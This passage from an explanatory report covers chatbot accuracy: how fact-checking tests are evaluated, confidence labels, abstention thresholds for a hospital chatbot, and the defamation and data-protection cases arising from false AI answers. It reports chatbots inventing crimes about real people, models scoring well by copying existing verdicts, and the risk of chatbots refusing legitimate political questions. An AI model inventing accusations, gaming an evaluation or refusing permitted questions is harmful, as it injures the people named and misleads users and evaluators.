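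Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. When researchers gave them summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched each claim, the best score was 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries, according to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o but lowered the scores of Google's models, which rarely cited a page.

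The result is much weaker evidence about claims that nobody has checked. Every summary came with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being tested was among the top six results 98 percent of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding the right summary and copying its verdict. The same shortcut helped with web search, where GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article for 46 percent of the claims.

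Matching claims to existing fact-checks is still useful when an old falsehood is repeated. But a new claim has no verdict to copy, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news. They could measure how much a matching fact-check matters by removing each claim's own article from the database and leaving only related ones. Removing only the verdicts would show whether the models can reach the right rating from the evidence.

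Someone also has to build the database, keep it up to date and resolve conflicts between sources. The system inherits any mistakes or slant in the material they choose. Building and maintaining the database is a lot of work for a service that covers all of politics, but less for a hospital, which already has leaflets and reference sheets that answer many of its patients' questions.

### Putting the missing context in

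An answer based on good sources can still omit caveats the reader needs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) put 60 practical questions to each of several models. For each model, 49 to 56 of the first answers lacked adequate caution about cause and effect, such as a reminder that two things can occur together without one causing the other.

Asking for accuracy in general terms made results worse in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, so a template should name the details to include. For a medical study, it might require the date, the participants, the size of the effect, the limits of the evidence and any serious dissent. It should allow "none found" for each item, or the model may invent a dispute to fill the space.

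EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) has a longer checklist for news, with 38 ways AI assistants can fail, most illustrated with examples from the broadcasters' study. Perplexity, for instance, attached 19 links to an answer about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them. Refusing a legitimate question also counts as a failure, so a system can't pass by declining every difficult question. The toolkit is a guide to diagnosing problems, and its effect on readers is unknown.

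If a caveat would change what the reader does, it belongs in the first sentence. The chatbot could begin, "A result of 36 is high for a woman at this laboratory but normal for a man." This is hardly longer than a misleading answer, and readers can see the condition without scrolling.

Sometimes only the user knows the missing detail. In Harvard Health's *AI in healthcare*, Dr. Rodman suggests asking the chatbot to interview you as a doctor would, instead of typing in a list of symptoms. This addresses a problem in Bean and colleagues' transcripts, where people often left out important symptoms at first. A developer could build the interview into the product, although some people may give up before the end.

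Templates can also cause harm when applied to every topic. Bailey warns against presenting "both sides" on subjects such as vaccine safety, where the evidence is settled. Google made a similar mistake when it tuned Gemini to show a range of people without accounting for historical prompts.

### Helping people decide when to check

Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that matches a model's real confidence can help people judge its answers. Confidence labels that don't match can mislead people. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people each read one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Some answers carried a confidence signal, which the researchers set to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

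On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The confidence label therefore affected their judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did, and an overconfident label could cancel out readers' own doubts.

Both effects were small, and the ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Numbers may also need explaining. In interviews with eight users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the system had double-checked its answer. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer can reduce overreliance, but Warren and colleagues cite a study in which it also made people reject more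 correct answers.

A warning is easy to add, but it is also easy to ignore. In the experiment by Liao and Sundar, trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half clicked it when checking was optional. McVerry reports that those who clicked were also less likely to accept the false claims.

A compulsory check would reach the other half too, but it would add a step to every answer, including the correct ones. People might soon click through without reading, which the experiment couldn't test because each person asked only one question. It makes sense to require such checks only for answers where a mistake would be serious. A real checking tool would also make mistakes.

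Links can backfire by reassuring people who never open them. Suppose that 60 out of 100 readers believe a wrong answer when it has no links. With links, 75 percent of those who don't open one believe it, while everyone who opens one spots the error. If *o* is the share of readers who open a link, the number who believe the answer is

75 × (1 − o)

The number of readers who believe the wrong answer falls below 60 only if more than 20 percent open a link. These numbers are invented, but Agarwal and Sen's data suggest that users clicked links inside AI Overviews no more than about ten times per 100 Overviews. If 10 percent of readers opened a link, 67 or 68 would believe the wrong answer, more than if the answer had no links.

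Removing the links would make answers harder to check. Showing the supporting sentence beside each claim is more promising, and Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people engage more with sources presented within the answer. If the system can't find a supporting sentence, readers have reason to doubt the claim.

AI help with checking may also make people worse at checking on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 67 people judged whether news items were real. They did 21 percent better on average while an AI was helping, but by the fourth week their unassisted performance on new items had fallen by 15.3 percent. The study is small, but a company that offers such a tool should also test how well its users do without it.

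### Asking the model to look again

Some guides recommend asking the model to check its own answer. The consultancy BCG has published the advice "Always ask twice". A journalist reports in Tom's Guide's *I test AI tools for a living* that far fewer obvious errors have appeared since adding prompts that make chatbots double-check their reasoning, but still verifies anything important. Both recommendations rest on personal experience.

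Controlled tests of asking models to reconsider their answers give mixed results. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on 29 open models, without giving them any new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 comparisons on reading comprehension, the closest of the three tests to rechecking a source, in 10 of 28 on arithmetic, and in 9 of 26 on cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17.4 to 43.0 percent on arithmetic, even though it changed 19 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. More forceful instructions to switch answers did more harm than good.

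Zhang gives a formula that explains why the results vary. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the second look corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Suppose a second look corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of right ones. A model that starts at 50 percent accuracy gains 12.5 points, but one that starts at 90 percent loses 1.5, because it has far more right answers to spoil.

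Other researchers found similar inconsistency. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), forcing models to reconsider mathematics problems raised one model's accuracy by 6 points and lowered another's by 4. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports small and inconsistent gains from telling small models that their answer was wrong and asking again. Some of those gains don't show better reasoning, because telling a model that "yes" is wrong gives away the answer. According to *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks that models make while reasoning only confirm their earlier results.

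A second answer is more useful as a warning that the first may be wrong. *Second Guess* (2026) treats a model's answer as "I don't know" if it changes. On 100 difficult questions, one small model got 47 right and 53 wrong. Discarding the answers that changed left 37 right and 21 wrong.

These tests mostly used small open models, so the best commercial chatbots may revise their answers more reliably. But the tests don't support asking twice as a general safeguard, especially for people who already trust the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues found that when a chatbot was wrong, participants who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer. Checks that bring in outside evidence have better support. Consumer Reports advises people with health questions to tell the chatbot to use only reputable medical sources, to open the links and to discuss what they find with a doctor.

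### A worked choice for a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to explain blood tests to patients. It takes 300 questions from real patient messages, keeps them private and uses them to test the finished product. Doctors mark each answer right or wrong and note any omission that would change what the patient does. The hospital also repeats some questions with the patient's sex, age or language changed, and adds questions that contain a false premise or describe an emergency. If the chatbot fails to direct a patient with an emergency to urgent care, the hospital delays the launch.

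Next, the hospital decides how sure the chatbot must be before it answers. If a wrong answer does λ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the penalty rule from exams, used in reverse, gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a λ of 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives a threshold of 99 percent. This chatbot explains results and doesn't diagnose, so the doctors choose a λ of 19, which gives 95 percent.

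A model's stated confidence may be unreliable, so the hospital asks each question five times and uses the agreement between the answers instead. The table shows invented results. Net value is the number of right answers minus λ times the number of wrong ones.

| Answers that agree | Right | Wrong | Net value if λ = 19 | Net value if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 196 | 4 | 120 | 184 |
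| Four | 54 | 6 | −60 | 36 |
| Three or fewer | 24 | 16 | −280 | −24 |

With a λ of 19, the chatbot should answer only when all five agree. This prevents 22 of the 26 wrong answers but also withholds 78 right ones. For low-risk questions, such as what ALT stands for, the doctors might set λ at 3 and also allow answers when four agree. The four remaining errors in 200 are a rate of 2 percent, but a true rate of about 5 percent could produce the same result by chance, so the hospital should confirm the cut-off on new questions.

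Abstention should come after other changes, because it would turn away a third of the questions, and checking for agreement can't catch a mistake the model makes every time, such as applying the men's limit to women. The hospital should start by giving the chatbot its own reference sheets and leaflets, and naming a member of staff to keep them current. If the paired questions still reveal a male default, the chatbot should ask for the patient's sex and the range printed on the report before interpreting a result. The hospital can then repeat the test, reset the cut-off for the errors that remain, and have the chatbot give the clinic's phone number whenever it abstains.

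The last test needs patient volunteers, whom the hospital could randomly give either the chatbot or the ordinary leaflet, show a sample result and ask what they would do next. If women shown an ALT of 36 are no more likely to say they would ring the clinic after using the chatbot than after reading the leaflet, the hospital may as well use the leaflet.

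## Deciding who is legally responsible

Suppose a home-repair website offers customers a chatbot that runs on another company's model. A customer asks about a local electrician, and the chatbot falsely replies that she has a conviction for fraud. The customer posts the answer in a neighbourhood group, and the electrician loses work. She might have a claim against the model's developer, the website or the customer.

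In the United States, a person suing for defamation has to show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and usually that the statement injured them. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. European countries each have their own law on false statements, and a German court has already issued a detailed ruling against Google.

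### Whether a reader would take the answer as fact

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three independent grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could not show damages.

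The first ground depends heavily on the reader. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and he had seen repeated warnings about errors. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The customer on the home-repair website may know nothing about training data and have no lawsuit to compare with the answer, so a court could treat a similar false statement differently.

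Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says its customers did believe what they read. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to its complaint, former customers had backed out after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and no judgment appears to have been reported. If it can prove its account, it will have shown that readers believed the false claim and that it lost money as a result, both of which were missing in Walters's case.

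Google has argued in an Illinois case that disclaimers prevent this kind of belief. Mealey's *Google* (2026) describes a January brief in which the company said ordinary users would not think AI Overviews convey facts. But people use search summaries to find facts, and the argument would be hard to reconcile with a summary that states an accusation without qualification. In the experiment by Liao and Sundar, a warning icon alone did not reduce people's trust in false health answers.

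A disclaimer may still help a company if readers saw and understood it. In Walters's case, the judge had evidence about the warnings Riehl received. A court in another case would need to know what the warning said, how prominent it was and whether it appeared beside the false answer.

### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

No employee at OpenAI decided to accuse Walters of embezzlement. Walters argued that the company was at fault for releasing ChatGPT knowing that it could produce false statements, but the judge rejected this argument. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* explains that the judge distinguished negligence from strict liability, under which a company is liable however careful it has been. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this particular output would probably be false.

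A developer can know that its model will defame some people without knowing whom, and the injured person may have no way to show which precaution would have prevented the error. Even after the judgment, a plaintiff might still prove negligence by showing that a company ignored a reasonable safeguard, such as checking accusations of crimes against the cited pages.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck makes stronger allegations about what a company knew. He sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports he later dropped that case. In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 outputs, including invented sexual assault accusations and a false criminal record.

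In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first output in the lawsuit on 14 August. If those letters identified the same claims and the responsible employees could have stopped them but did nothing, that could support a finding of actual malice. Starbuck will have to show what particular people at Google knew, because attributing a state of mind to the company as a whole is not enough.

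Adams did not decide whether any of this happened. Delaware allows a case to continue if the alleged facts could possibly support it, and the parties can then demand evidence from each other. Google had also agreed, for this motion only, to assume that an AI output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore contradicts the Walters decision less directly than it might appear, because the Georgia judge had evidence that the Delaware judge did not yet have.

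Some of Starbuck's allegations come from Google's chatbot. He says its responses included admissions that it had sent false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a deliberate political bias. Adams accepted that this was possible at such an early stage. At trial, the responses would be weak evidence without supporting company records, because a chatbot that invents a criminal record can also invent a user count or an explanation of its own design.

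Notifying a company about a false claim may not stop the claim from returning in different words. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that James Keene, a former FBI operative, has accused Google of repeatedly describing him as a murderer serving a life sentence. His amended complaint, filed in October 2026, includes an AI Overview from that June, more than a year after the first false statements it alleges. In September, the judge allowed part of the case to proceed, but Keene has not yet proved his allegations. If he does, a court may have to decide whether Google should have blocked the underlying claim or only the wording he reported.

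### Whether Google is hosting someone else's words

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives websites a powerful defence. It generally prevents courts from treating a website or its users as the publisher of information supplied by somebody else. For example, the electrician can usually sue a customer who writes a false review of her, but not the site that hosts it.

The defence is weaker for a generated answer because the model composes the sentence. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Google did not raise Section 230 in its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case, so Adams did not rule on it. A company would have a stronger defence if its chatbot copied a defamatory sentence word for word from someone else's page.

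LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May in a case brought by a publishing house and one of its businesses. When someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested, an AI Overview gave the answer "yes" and described dubious business practices. The Overview linked the publisher to unrelated firms and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

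The court held that the Overview was Google's own statement. It had its own wording and structure, and it made a connection that none of the linked pages made. Google therefore could not use the protection that European law gives to companies hosting other people's content.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had limited the liability of search engines because they could not reasonably check every page they listed, and people needed them to find anything on the web. LG München I found these reasons less persuasive for AI Overviews. Google can compare a summary with the pages it came from, and people can search without a summary. If Google were not responsible, the publisher would also have had nobody to sue over the invented connection, since the linked websites had never made it.

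Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the Overview made a complete statement that people could understand without opening anything else. It compared users who read only the Overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page. It also pointed out that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its sources.

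The publisher sought an order to stop the statements, which German law can grant without proof of fault. Compensation would generally require fault. Google can be fined up to €250,000 each time it violates the order. The original Overviews no longer appeared, but the court found a risk that they would return, because the outputs varied and Google had not made a binding promise to stop.

The publisher won only in part. The court required Google to show that seriously damaging factual claims were true, but it considered the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector less damaging. The publisher had to show that this claim was false and had not done so, so the court refused to ban it.

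*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that the Munich ruling was not final and that Google planned to appeal. A Berlin court considered AI search days later, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz says the two courts took different approaches, so the Munich decision should not be treated as a settled European rule.

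### The website and the customer

Google both develops and deploys its AI Overviews, so these cases do not show how courts would divide responsibility between the home-repair website and the developer that supplies its AI. The Munich court held Google responsible because it offered the AI to users and controlled the algorithms. The website also offers AI to users, but the developer has most of the control over the algorithms. German courts might therefore hold both responsible, especially if each could have stopped the claim.

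Under US law, the website might argue that Section 230 protects it because the developer supplied the false words. That argument would be weaker if the website had given the chatbot a false record or told it to make judgements about local tradespeople. Otherwise, the website that offered the chatbot to customers could have more protection than the developer that made the model. A contract could require either company to reimburse the other, but it would not by itself prevent the electrician from suing.

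Repeating a false statement can make someone liable for it, even if they name the source. But the customer who posts the chatbot's answer online may have a defence, because Section 230 protects users as well as websites. In 2006, California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. The protection would not cover an accusation the customer added, or a printed leaflet containing the answer. In Germany, the electrician could seek a court order against someone who spreads a false claim, as well as against the person who first makes it.

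Other duties can make the user responsible for checking. Lawyers, for example, can face sanctions for filing citations that a chatbot invented.

### A duty to keep personal data accurate

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The reply also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority.

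The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires organisations responsible for personal data to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies even if only Holmen read the false answer, whereas defamation would be difficult to prove in that case because it requires someone else to have seen the statement.

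By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, which no longer generated the same story about Holmen. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to fine the company. No decision on the complaint appears to be public.

Errors about a person are technically hard to correct because a language model does not store each person's details in a separate record that staff can edit. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's incorrect date of birth, noyb said OpenAI had offered to block information but could not correct it. Whether a model contains personal data is also disputed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in December 2024 that authorities should decide this case by case.

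In May 2024, a European Data Protection Board task force said that warning users about ChatGPT's errors was useful but not enough to comply with the GDPR's accuracy duty. The regulation's phrase "every reasonable step" still leaves room to argue about what a developer can do, and no regulator can expect a perfect answer to every question about every person.

The duty also protects only people, so the Munich publisher, a company, could not rely on the GDPR. The electrician could rely on it over the false conviction. If the website decided why and how the chatbot used her data, it might be responsible as well as the developer. Calling the post a private matter would not necessarily exempt the customer, because the exemption for household activities does not generally cover publishing information to an unrestricted audience.

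### Careless speech

These laws work best when an output names someone. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford address falsehoods that often name no one. They use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident outputs that contain subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. An output can also mislead by leaving out uncertainty or another important view.

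One such answer may do little damage, but the three researchers worry that many small errors gradually weaken science, education and the facts people share in a democracy. A summary that leaves out a study's limitations may slightly mislead thousands of readers without causing any of them a loss worth suing over.

Existing duties can fail to protect people like the woman who received the men's limit for her ALT test. The answer "the limit is 40" does not damage anyone's reputation. It is also not about an identified person, so the GDPR's accuracy duty may not help. If she becomes ill, she could try to claim compensation, but she would have to connect the illness to the answer.

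Product liability law may not fill the gap. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had a skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The advice should have said minutes, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. A new EU directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It still distinguishes software from information, so it is unclear how courts will treat a chatbot whose main function is to provide information. The directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, and would not compensate society for becoming less well informed.

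Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examined European human rights law and EU rules on AI, online platforms and liability. They found that duties to tell the truth were limited to particular sectors and that language model providers had no general duty of this kind. They propose creating one, drawing on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. They also draw on an earlier German decision, discussed by the Munich court, that held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

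Their proposal would require providers to reduce careless speech and use open, democratic processes to decide how to align models with the truth. A regulator could require a company to test for errors and omissions, show its sources, communicate uncertainty and correct problems that outsiders report, without necessarily punishing it for every false sentence. A narrow system, such as one that only answers questions about voting, would be easier to regulate than a general chatbot.

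### Free expression and disputed truths

A legal duty to tell the truth could give governments too much influence over what people read. An official might call criticism of the government inaccurate, and to avoid a fine, a company might make its chatbot refuse political questions. Readers have an interest in receiving information even if the machine generating it has no opinion to express.

The Munich court gave limited weight to Google's own free speech because the Overview came from an algorithm and was mainly a commercial service. That reasoning is persuasive for an invented link between two businesses but less so as a general rule for chatbots, because a restriction could also prevent users from receiving legitimate arguments or using the system to express their own views. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements are not automatically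 outside constitutional protection, so a broad legal duty to be truthful would probably face a serious challenge there.

Even a regulator acting in good faith would struggle to decide what counts as true when sources disagree, as they did over India's share of the world's merchant sailors, or when an omission misleads only some readers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want open processes partly so that neither a government nor a private company controls these decisions alone. But an open process can still reach a wrong answer, and a majority can be hostile to a view that later proves correct.

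The proposal is therefore strongest as a duty about how companies test and correct their systems, with stricter requirements for questions whose answers can be checked independently. It could cover wrong drug doses and voting deadlines without asking officials to decide which view of a war is correct. It would miss some of the subtle political bias that worries the three researchers, but extending it to that bias would increase the risk of censorship.

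### What the EU AI Act requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers agreed to give providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The main duties as of December 2026 are:

- Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, with exceptions such as tools that only assist with standard editing.
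- Companies and others using AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass as authentic.
- They must also disclose generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Article 50 also requires users of emotion recognition and certain biometric systems to inform the people exposed to them. None of these duties requires the output to be correct. A news site could comply by labelling a false article as AI-generated. It could also publish the article without a label if an editor had reviewed it but missed the error.

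The labels can help people recognise a deepfake or trace where a text came from. They are much less useful for deciding whether to believe a chatbot, because its right and wrong answers carry the same label. The woman with an ALT of 36 may know that she is talking to a machine, but she still needs to know that the limit of 40 applies to men.
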